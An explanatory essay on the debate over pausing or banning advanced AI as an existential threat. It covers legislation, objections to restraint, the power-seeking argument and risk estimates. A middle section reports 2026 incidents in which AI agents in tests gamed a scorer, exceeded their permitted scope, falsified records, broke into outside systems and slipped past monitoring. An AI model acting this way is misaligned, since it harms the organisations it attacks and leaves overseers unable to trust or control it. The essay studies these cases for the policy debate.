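# Should AI Development Be Limited as an Existential Threat, or Is Restraint Futile?

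## What would it mean to limit AI development because it threatens humanity?

Some researchers, politicians and company heads believe that artificial intelligence could one day kill everyone or leave humanity permanently unable to decide its own future, so they want the work that could lead there slowed, paused or forbidden. Others take the danger nearly as seriously but oppose such limits. They argue that humanity needs the technology, or that any limit would fail or backfire, and that safety research and ordinary regulation should come first. The debate is older than the present AI industry, but legislatures took it up in the 2020s. By September 2026, lawmakers in the United States and Britain had introduced bills to ban the most advanced systems outright, though no government had enacted such a ban.

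### The vocabulary

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. People can survive an existential catastrophe, for example if they live on under machines that they could never overrule.

The systems in dispute are mostly *frontier models*, the most capable general AI models at a given time. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was a frontier model then but is now far behind the frontier. Developers train such a model by having computers repeatedly adjust a vast number of internal values until it does well on its data and tasks. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour by hand, so developers learn much of what a model can do only after training it. They can, however, know its *training compute* beforehand. This is the total number of calculations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each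 of which adds or multiplies two numbers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, wrote in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that most researchers regard this total as a good proxy for a model's power. Many proposed limits are therefore based on a number of operations. A Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 set its threshold at 10²⁶.

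*Superintelligence* means an AI system that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every domain that matters, and several leading companies say they aim to build one. One route to it is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. *Alignment* means making a system pursue what its developers and users intend, and the term also covers research on how to do this. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, stop or steer an AI system. The fear is that recursive self-improvement will increase AI capabilities faster than alignment research can keep up, and that people will find out only after they have lost control.

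### From conditions on release to a permanent ban

"Limiting AI" can mean anything from a safety test to a prison sentence. This table lists the main kinds of restraint, from mildest to strictest.

| Limit | Whom it binds | What it forbids | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on release | Developers who want to put a model into use | Releasing a model that has not passed a test or won approval | It applies afresh to every new model |
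| Pacing | Companies at the frontier | Raising capabilities faster than a set rate | When the parties or the law relax the rate |
| Pause | Companies at the frontier | Training models above a stated level | After a stated period |
| Moratorium on superintelligence | Everyone whom the law or treaty covers | Building superintelligence | Once stated conditions hold |
| Permanent ban | Everyone whom the law or treaty covers | Building or using superintelligence | Never, short of repeal |

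Conditions on releasing a model don't limit what a company can train, so they come too late for people who worry mainly about what the model might do in the laboratory before its release.

Pacing limits how fast AI is developed. OpenAI suggested a version of this early on, in a passage that the Future of Life Institute later quoted back to the company, saying that the most advanced efforts might at some point agree "to limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models". Even a modest-sounding limit could have a large effect within a few years. If the largest training run had been growing fourfold a year and companies agreed to hold it to twofold, after three years it would be 8 times its original size instead of 64 times. World leaders took up the idea of pacing at the United Nations in September 2026. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026),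 Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed their calls but complained that the urgency of the situation demanded practical solutions.

The best-known proposal for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called for all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. The institute explained that the pause would apply only to the largest training runs, which only "a very small pool of actors" could carry out, and would not affect AI research in general or products already on the market.

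A moratorium ends when certain conditions hold, so it matters who writes them. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) would end its moratorium once there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in", but it appoints nobody to judge whether either exists. If scientists never agree, the moratorium becomes a ban. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, applies to buildings instead of models. It would stop the construction of new data centres until a law protecting the public from AI is in force, a condition that is at least easy to check.

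The clearest text proposing a permanent ban is the summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar published in September 2026. The act would prohibit any person or entity from developing or deploying superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, companies would face "the corporate death penalty", and a new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban. The definition covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Superintelligence usually means greatly exceeding people at almost everything, which is a much higher bar, so under a strict reading the ban would apply to systems well short of it.

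The bill also shows that a legislator can choose more than one row of the table. Alongside the ban, it would pause advanced AI development until the agency has rules in place. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Cappelletti thought the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a similar prohibition that month as a private member's bill.

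Companies can also limit themselves. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the two lawmakers' announcement of their bill, cites several such promises. Anthropic promised in 2023 to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the technology outpaced its safeguards, and OpenAI and Meta later made similar pledges to stop development. Such a promise binds only the company that makes it, and the company decides when its condition has been met.

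### Three claims that people run together

People who say that humanity should limit AI because it is an existential threat are making at least two claims. The claim about danger is that AI is such a threat, and the claim about desirability is that limits would be worth having despite all their drawbacks. Usually they also make a claim about feasibility without noticing, which is that someone could impose those limits and make them hold.

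Plenty of people accept that AI could threaten humanity without going on to support limits. Around the turn of the century, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through" the technologies to come, which still allows for an alarming chance of failure. In 2023 he signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Yet he has championed the technology throughout his career because he thinks its benefits include something close to immortality. Bill Gates also signed the 2023 statement. Two months earlier, he had not signed the pause letter, because he did not think that asking one particular group to pause would solve the problem. He doubted that the limit would work, which is compatible with fearing what it was meant to prevent.

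Others want a limit but doubt that they can adopt one alone. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute guessed that the laboratories would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue. Three years later some of their heads more or less confirmed this, in remarks that Sanders's office collected in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. A month later Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same. Both men's support depends on whether others would join. A pause might achieve a lot if everybody observed it but may achieve very little if only one company did, so a person can consistently favour the first and oppose the second.

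People can also support a limit without believing that AI is an existential threat. *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the Future of Life Institute's announcement of its 2025 statement, lists economic displacement first, then civil liberties, dignity and national security, and human extinction last. Someone who finds extinction far-fetched but expects to lose their livelihood could sign the statement in good conscience. And an industry lobbyist who warns that a bill would cripple American AI has conceded that a limit is feasible, because the complaint makes sense only if the bill would work.

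The claims are still related, because a greater danger can justify a limit with greater drawbacks. But someone who has shown that AI is dangerous still has to show that a particular limit would reduce the danger enough to outweigh its drawbacks, and that enough of the relevant companies and states would obey it.

### Futility, perversity, jeopardy

The objections to restraint are numerous, and an old scheme from political economy helps to sort them. The economist Albert Hirschman studied the resistance to three great waves of reform: the civil rights of the French Revolution, the extension of the vote, and the welfare state. He found opponents making the same few arguments each time. He presented them in a lecture, *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), and then in a book, *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). Applied to AI, they look like this:

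- Futility: the measure will not make a dent. If American companies stop, Chinese ones carry on and superintelligence arrives regardless.
- Perversity: the measure will worsen the problem that it is meant to solve. The careful developers obey, and the reckless ones take the lead.
- Jeopardy: the measure will cost something valuable. Patients wait longer for new medicines, or governments build a surveillance system to police computers.

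Hirschman's own jeopardy thesis centered more narrowly on the fear that a new reform would wreck an older one. The wider definition in *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022), a journal article on the three objections, suits AI better. It includes damage to any other goal or value, such as liberty or economic growth.

The objection that a pause would have no effect is in tension with the objection that it would be sharply counterproductive. Hirschman observed that it is hard to argue both about the same measure, so the two arguments usually come from different critics. A pause cannot both leave the race unchanged and cause the least scrupulous competitor to win. An opponent of restraint can reasonably argue that one or the other will happen, depending on who joins, but that argument requires some estimate of who would join.

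The scheme cannot show that an objection is wrong, as one of Hirschman's own examples illustrates. In 1790 Edmund Burke predicted that the French Revolution, undertaken for liberty, would end in the rule of "an ignoble oligarchy". This is a textbook perversity argument, yet Hirschman found it remarkable how early Burke had foreseen the outcome. According to *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, evidence sometimes supports these objections, but they are often speculation.

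Hirschman later returned to the book in The American Prospect and advised reformers to take the objections seriously, since opponents are good at spotting a proposal's real dangers. He also described a memorandum on an American plan to collect child support directly from absent fathers' wages. It listed every way the plan might backfire, from fathers pressing for abortions to fathers moving to another state under a new name. He pointed out that people can imagine such reactions without knowing much about how often they will occur. The same is true of lists of the ways an AI pause could go wrong.

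In the same essay, Hirschman also criticized reformers. He most wanted them to stop arguing that disaster will follow unless society acts at once, which is exactly the form the case for restraining AI takes. But he was objecting to disasters that reformers had imagined or exaggerated, so his criticism doesn't settle whether the threat from AI is real. He was just as impatient with appeals to the direction of history, which are common among people who call advanced AI inevitable.

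### From relinquishment to prohibition

An early landmark in the modern argument for restraint is "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (2000), an essay by Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Joy feared genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves, so one accident or malicious act could spread without limit. Unlike nuclear weapons, which had needed rare materials and government laboratories, these technologies would need mainly knowledge, and private companies were pursuing them for profit. Joy rejected escape into space, as well as defensive shields, which he thought would be about as dangerous as the products they stopped. He instead proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting development of the technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to abandon biological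 weapons, though he admitted that compliance would be far harder to check in commercial fields, where firms guard their secrets. Within weeks, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) dismissed relinquishment as unrealistic.

When the idea returned to wide public attention in March 2023, it was narrower and more manageable. Joy had wanted to restrict kinds of knowledge, while the pause letter, published about a week after GPT-4 came out, concerned only a handful of very large computations. Its signers described an "out-of-control race" among laboratories whose products not even their creators could understand or reliably control. They wanted a six-month pause to write shared safety protocols that independent experts would audit. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and Elon Musk, but the industry did not pause. Sam Altman, the head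 of OpenAI, said that the letter missed "most technical nuance about where we need the pause". Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger, thought six months was absurdly little and wanted an indefinite halt.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, took the opposite approach and proposed no limit at all. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a single sentence, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it, as did Bengio and his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The center wanted to make it easier to talk about the most severe risks and to let experts see how many of their colleagues shared the worry. Because the statement was so short, it attracted people who would have agreed on little else, including the heads of companies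 that went on building larger models.

The October 2025 statement, by contrast, named a remedy and let signers supply their own reasons. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from the left and the right, and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The pause letter would have stopped training runs that companies could start the following week, whereas the proposed prohibition covered a kind of system that companies were still working towards and left ordinary AI products alone. In 2026, several leaders of AI companies also asked governments for oversight and a slower pace, and Cappelletti reported that some of the companies' employees endorsed the Sanders and Casar ban.

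## How strong is the case that AI could destroy or permanently disempower humanity?

The danger would come from systems that nobody has built, so the case for it rests mainly on an argument. Today's systems provide evidence for some of the argument's premises but very little for others, particularly the premise that a machine trying to overpower humanity would succeed.

### The argument, premise by premise

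In its usual form the argument has four premises:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. Their goals may differ from what people want.
3. Almost any goal gives a system reasons to gain resources and resist correction.
4. A sufficiently capable system that acted on those reasons would succeed.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the philosophical literature, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini call the core of this case the Problem of Power-Seeking. They add that someone would have to build and deploy a power-seeking system despite the danger, a step people tend to skip.

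The first premise doesn't require superintelligence. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes two routes to extreme power. In the first, AI systems reach roughly human ability and recursive self-improvement takes them far beyond it. In the second, they never get far past human ability, but there are millions of them and people have put them in charge of much of the economy and the weapons.

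*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the most uncompromising case for the second premise. They argue that nobody directly chooses a model's goals, because nobody writes its behaviour by hand. Many different sets of goals could earn the same score in training but lead to different behaviour in new circumstances. They compare this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants and produced humans who like sweet food and later used chemistry to invent sweeteners with no calories. They argue that nobody could have predicted this from the selection pressure alone.

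The comparison with evolution is suggestive but loose, because developers inspect their systems and retrain those that go wrong, and evolution involved neither step. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that correction works only on a system too weak to prevent it. In their view, a company could fix every fault in its weaker systems and still fail with the first one able to overpower humanity, and it would not get a second try.

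Philosophers call the third premise *instrumental convergence*. A system whose only goal is to prove theorems can prove more of them with more computers, and none once it is switched off. So it has a reason to acquire computers and stay on, even without any ill will towards people. But it may not act on that reason, just as most people have some reason to steal but don't, because they care more about other things. *Defending Alignment*, Svarc's commentary on the survival-stories paper, argues that instrumental convergence may not lead a system as far as destroying humanity. Fear of retaliation also restrains people and states, though Cappelen and colleagues, replying to their critics, doubt that humanity could deter machines vastly more powerful than itself.

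Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how a superintelligence would defeat humanity, but they expect it to win, just as a spectator can tell that a much stronger chess player will win without predicting the moves. The comparison makes their argument look stronger than it is, because chess players start with the same pieces and need nothing from outside the board. An AI trying to defeat humanity would start out on computers that people own and supply with electricity, and it would need factories or human accomplices. Nobody knows how far greater intelligence would make up for these disadvantages.

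They conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. That much confidence requires near-certainty at every step. Someone who is 90% sure of each of the four premises, assuming the earlier ones hold, should be about 66% sure of the conclusion (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split a similar argument into six premises, gave each at least a 40% chance of being true, and put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. A year later he raised that estimate to more than 10%.

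### Four ways to survive

Carlsmith's method tends to make catastrophe look unlikely, since every extra premise is one more thing that has to go wrong. Cappelen and colleagues work in the opposite direction. They ask what would have to happen for humanity to survive, and they find four main *survival stories*:

- Technical plateau: the science proves too hard, and AI never becomes powerful enough to threaten humanity.
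- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it powerful enough.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but destroying humanity would not serve their goals.
- Oversight: some powerful systems would destroy humanity if they could, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity needs only one of these to come true. The chance of catastrophe is therefore the chance that all four fail:

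P(catastrophe) = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄

Each *f* is the chance that one story fails, assuming the earlier ones already have. Suppose the chance of failure is 0.9 for the technical plateau, 0.8 for a ban, 0.5 for alignment and 0.6 for oversight. The product is 0.216, or about 22%. If alignment research goes well and the chance that alignment fails drops to 0.25, the product halves to 10.8%. If the research goes badly and that chance rises to 0.9, the product rises to 38.9%.

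Cutting a layer's chance of failure by ten percentage points lowers the total more when that layer is already fairly reliable. In the same example, cutting the ban's chance of failure from 0.8 to 0.7 lowers the total from 21.6% to 18.9%, while cutting alignment's from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers it to 17.3%.

Cappelen and colleagues worked out the total for several imaginary people. They listed each story's chance of success, and this table shows the corresponding chances of failure.

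| Outlook | Technical plateau fails | Ban fails | Alignment fails | Oversight fails | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 65.6% |

The pessimist gives each layer nine times the chance of failure that the strong optimist does, and the pessimist's total is 6,561 times as high. Cappelen and colleagues infer that anyone who wants to rule out a significant risk needs unreasonable confidence in the survival stories. That seems right, but the same arithmetic means that people who disagree moderately about each layer can reach vastly different totals, and the method can't show who is right.

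Each layer's chance of failure also has to assume that the earlier layers have failed. The competition that defeats a ban would probably also rush alignment research and lead companies to skimp on oversight. Someone might give each layer a 50% chance of failing on its own, but an 80% chance for each of the others once the first has failed. They would then put the chance that every layer fails at 25.6%, about four times the moderate optimist's estimate.

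Cappelen and colleagues give reasons for pessimism about every layer. They expect developers to deliberately build systems that take sides, because companies will want AI workers that promote the company's interests against those of other people. If a powerful system were indifferent to humanity and left, the danger would remain, because the laboratories would go back to work on one they could exploit. Oversight depends on fallible people and off-switches, and small risks accumulate. A steady risk of one in a thousand per year adds up to about 5% over 50 years and 63% over 1,000.

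That last calculation shows how much their pessimism depends on the time frame. They consider the next few thousand years, over which almost any danger that nobody removes becomes likely, whereas a legislator voting on a pause may be thinking of the next twenty. However, their definition of catastrophe covers only extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It leaves out a world in which machines rule but people keep a good deal of personal freedom. The figures would be higher if permanent rule by machines always counted as an existential catastrophe.

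The philosopher Vredenburgh finds the reversal refreshing because it classifies the ways humanity could survive more clearly. It also shifts the burden of proof. The model assumes that destruction is certain once all four layers have failed, which implicitly restates the fourth premise of the original argument. Cappelen and colleagues do consider hostile systems that keep failing through bad luck or that rival AIs hold in check, but they treat these as edge cases. A sceptic could reasonably count them as a fifth layer.

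### What experts estimate

The largest survey of AI researchers is already out of date. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, about 15% of those it invited. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median estimate was usually 5%. Most respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

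Respondents were randomly assigned different wordings of some questions, which shows how much the wording affected their answers. The median estimate of the chance that AI advances would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%. When the question specified that this would happen because people could not control AI, the median was 10%, even though the second event is one way for the first to happen and so can't be more likely. The gap in answers about timing was even stranger. Respondents gave even odds that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but not that machines could fully automate every *occupation* until 2116.

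Forecasters with a good record are much less worried than AI experts. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, AI experts gave a median 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while "superforecasters", who had done unusually well at predicting world events, gave 0.38%. Months of argument between the two groups did little to close the gap. The institute also asked members of the public about human extinction. The median answer was a few per cent among those who answered in percentages, but less than one in a million among those who answered in odds and saw examples of very rare events. Many people seem to say "5%" to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

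Severin Field's *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two camps, one viewing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. About 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. This may be because the arguments persuade people who hear them, or because people who are already worried seek them out.

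These numbers can't be tested the way weather forecasts can. A forecaster who says "70% chance of rain" every few days soon learns whether the figure was any good, but nobody has a record of predicting extinctions, and skill at building AI is not skill at predicting what it will do to the world. Other research uses the figures anyway. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes a 15% chance of catastrophe in its model of rivalry between states. It cites the 5% median, the 38% to 51% range and an older survey's 31% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. The choice of 15% isn't absurd, but it doesn't match any of those figures. The surveys do establish that worry about extinction is common among people who know the technology well, but not whether the true figure is nearer 1% or 30%.

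### What the incidents of 2026 add

These surveys all predate the summer of 2026, when AI companies had to explain why their models had broken into other organizations' computers. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of tens of thousands of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own using software tools. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let in three outside investigators for six days. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

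The agents had a narrow motive: they wanted to score well on a test. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents stuck on those tasks started looking for ways to cheat the automated scorer. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed interest in learning how the scorer worked. Within hours the group had found a cheat that would have earned full marks, but did not use it because they expected a further check, which OpenAI was not running.

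This is real evidence for the second and third premises. In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and went on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. At least 7% of the transcripts contained records that the agents had falsified as an experiment, so that they appeared to do one thing while doing another. The agents were only trying to get a passing score, but they collected passwords, computers and allies because these were useful, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts.

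The incident is also relevant to oversight. A few days before the attack, agents had caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal systems. The company investigated, paused some tests, wiped the system and restarted. About a day later, the agents were communicating through it again.

It provides much less support for a prediction of extinction. METR found no sign that the agents wanted independence or wished anyone harm, and they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people rather than automated checks. When one proposed emailing a stranger from a hijacked account, another vetoed the plan as social engineering, and the first obeyed. Most of the leading agents stopped abruptly when their runs ended, apparently for reasons unrelated to the attack, and Hugging Face locked out the others. The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have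 behaved worse in other circumstances. They also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during hacking tests. The instructions said there was no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the tests and there was. In July the company had called the first three cases closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. It now says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote.

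Anthropic changed its mind after experiments in which researchers reran Claude Mythos 5, the model in the case that worried them most, from various points in the incident and altered the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Fresh copies that saw the same evidence without the preceding context were much more likely to recognize a real system. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue the task. One of the company's monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the case because it too accepted that reasoning.

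Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task. Its other models also behaved less badly. An internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, but it continued in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as allowed, and it attacked far less often after encountering clues that the attack wasn't allowed.

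Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, wrote that the Hugging Face incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Platformer. Cotra had in mind a takeover that begins inside an AI company, and another equally large jump in the agents' scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness. The computer scientist Alan Woodward told Scientific American that the system had not really been running amok. They can both be right, because the agents were pursuing a task too hard, which is less sinister than rebelling, and the argument for existential risk doesn't depend on rebellion. Cotra's estimate does depend on the next jump being possible and on nobody stopping it, and no incident has tested those conditions.

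Sterri and Skjelbred point out in *Automation and Its Discontents* that people who profit from AI may present an accident as a fixable glitch. That description is partly fair for the break-ins at Anthropic, which the company says proper isolation from the internet would have prevented. But it doesn't cover the models' dispositions. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models still did so about 30% of the time. All three models may have recognized that they were in a simulation, so the rates in real life could differ.

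### The sceptics against the record

The most developed alternative is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society but took decades and stayed under human control. They argue that even a highly capable system has little power until people give it money, access and authority, which organizations do slowly, after it has proved reliable at less important work. They think a system that would turn the world into paperclips when asked to make some would have failed at many smaller tasks first. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative and prefer to make society resilient to accidents and misuse of every kind.

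The July attack partly conflicts with the normal-technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow deployment to filter out dangerous systems, but about 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell. No customer had given them authority over anything. They gained their access from inside a laboratory's own tests, and their skill at small tasks was enough to make them dangerous at larger ones. But ordinary security would have prevented or limited much of the damage. Anthropic also found that its newest live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its own incidents, largely as the normal-technology view would predict.

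Narayanan and Kapoor clarified their position in November 2025, when they published a list of points of agreement with the *AI 2027* team. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a few years. Both sides agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI systems must not control critical infrastructure, and that a strong form of artificial general intelligence would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the near future. This narrows the dispute considerably. The normal-technology view offers reasons to expect slow change and effective control, but much of that reassurance no longer applies if strong artificial general intelligence arrives soon.

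Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, has called talk of an existential threat nonsense. One of his objections is that language models learn to predict text and lack an internal model of the world, so they can't properly reason or plan and will not lead to human-level intelligence. The 2026 incidents are evidence against the part about planning. Over several days the agents at OpenAI divided up work, appointed coordinators and handed unfinished projects to successors, and single runs in the Anthropic incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. LeCun may still be right that such systems lack something essential, but they can evidently plan a large break-in without it.

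LeCun also objects that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. Humans have that desire because they evolved as a social species, and engineers don't have to build it into machines. The incidents don't contradict this, but the agents sought control over other people's computers because it would help them pass a test, without any apparent desire for control itself. LeCun proposes to give future systems objectives and guardrails that they can't escape. OpenAI's agents had explicit instructions to use only the intended method and put enormous effort into getting around them, though LeCun could answer that written instructions are not the guardrails he has in mind.

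Other objections circulate mainly in the press, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) assesses three of them. One, associated with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. This objection is about what deserves attention, so it could be correct without making extinction less likely. Another is that the real danger is flawed people who misuse AI or trust it too much. People did make mistakes in 2026, when they set impossible tasks and left tests connected to the internet, but nobody asked for the break-ins or wanted them.

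The third objection is that a catastrophe would take many steps, so people would have plenty of chances to intervene, as Hugging Face did in July when it cut the agents off. But people can only use a chance to intervene if they notice it. In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's safety case for Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". METR added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That was true of public use, but during a test in January an early version of the same model had broken into outside systems, and Anthropic did not find out until August.

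## Why do some hold that humanity needs advanced AI despite the danger?

A person can accept that AI might kill everyone and still want it soon, if they think life without it is deadly too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, comes close to this view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet, and he called for slower progress. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, also wrote there that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and that not building it "deprives humanity of benefits".

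### Four reasons to want it

The most immediate reason is disease. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom writes that about 170,000 people die every day. He thinks superintelligence could find cures for all diseases and restore old people to youthful health, so each day without it means deaths that it could have prevented. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", though more slowly.

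Amodei expects AI to greatly speed up economic growth, which matters most to people who are poor now. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, which doubles incomes every 35 years. At 10% a year, a rate some economists think AI might make possible, incomes would double every seven years.

AI might also protect humanity from other catastrophes. Bostrom suggests that an aligned superintelligence could help governments avoid war and counter new biological weapons. But he admits that the world may become more dangerous first, because systems just short of superintelligence could spread the ability to make such weapons.

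Some longtermists, who give great weight to the interests of future generations, add that some futures may be impossible without AI. They doubt that unaided humans could settle other star systems, or even protect themselves indefinitely from asteroids and supervolcanoes. On this view, giving up advanced AI forever would be an existential catastrophe, even if nobody died as a result. This is a serious objection to a permanent ban but a weak one to a pause, since settling other star systems a century later would lose very little. The argument also assumes that people could never develop the same technologies more slowly without AI, which nobody knows.

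Disease and poverty are reasons to want advanced AI soon, because people who die before it arrives never benefit. Its benefits to people in the distant future are only a reason to want it eventually. Protection against war and pandemics is somewhere between the two in urgency, depending on how likely those disasters are in any given decade.

### What AI had delivered by late 2026

The promised benefits of advanced AI are easiest to believe in mathematics. In September 2026, an internal OpenAI system proved that smooth fluid motion can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The question had been open for roughly 90 years (OpenAI, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The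 proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Volunteers confirmed it within a day (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

These results are extraordinary, but mathematics is an unusually favourable field because software can check a proof without a laboratory or clinical trial, even before any human understands it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge published no readable version of the proof because written drafts ran to more than 250,000 pages.

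Results in the other sciences are more modest. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they reported saving almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week would allow about 20% more research if every part of the work sped up equally, but some parts speed up less than others. The scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and spent substantial time checking AI output. If a project is half desk work and half experiments, an AI that did all the desk work instantly would only double its pace.

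A case from microbiology shows both the promise and the limit of AI in research. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread resistance to antibiotics. In 2024, before they had published the answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, an AI agent. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* recounts that within two days the agent returned five possible explanations, with the team's own at the top. Having that explanation at the start would have saved them years, but they could recognize it as correct because they had already done the experiments.

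In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT, and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), Anthropic examined 207,049 research sessions with Claude and found that scientists used the model most where it already performed well, and less on the problems they considered hardest.

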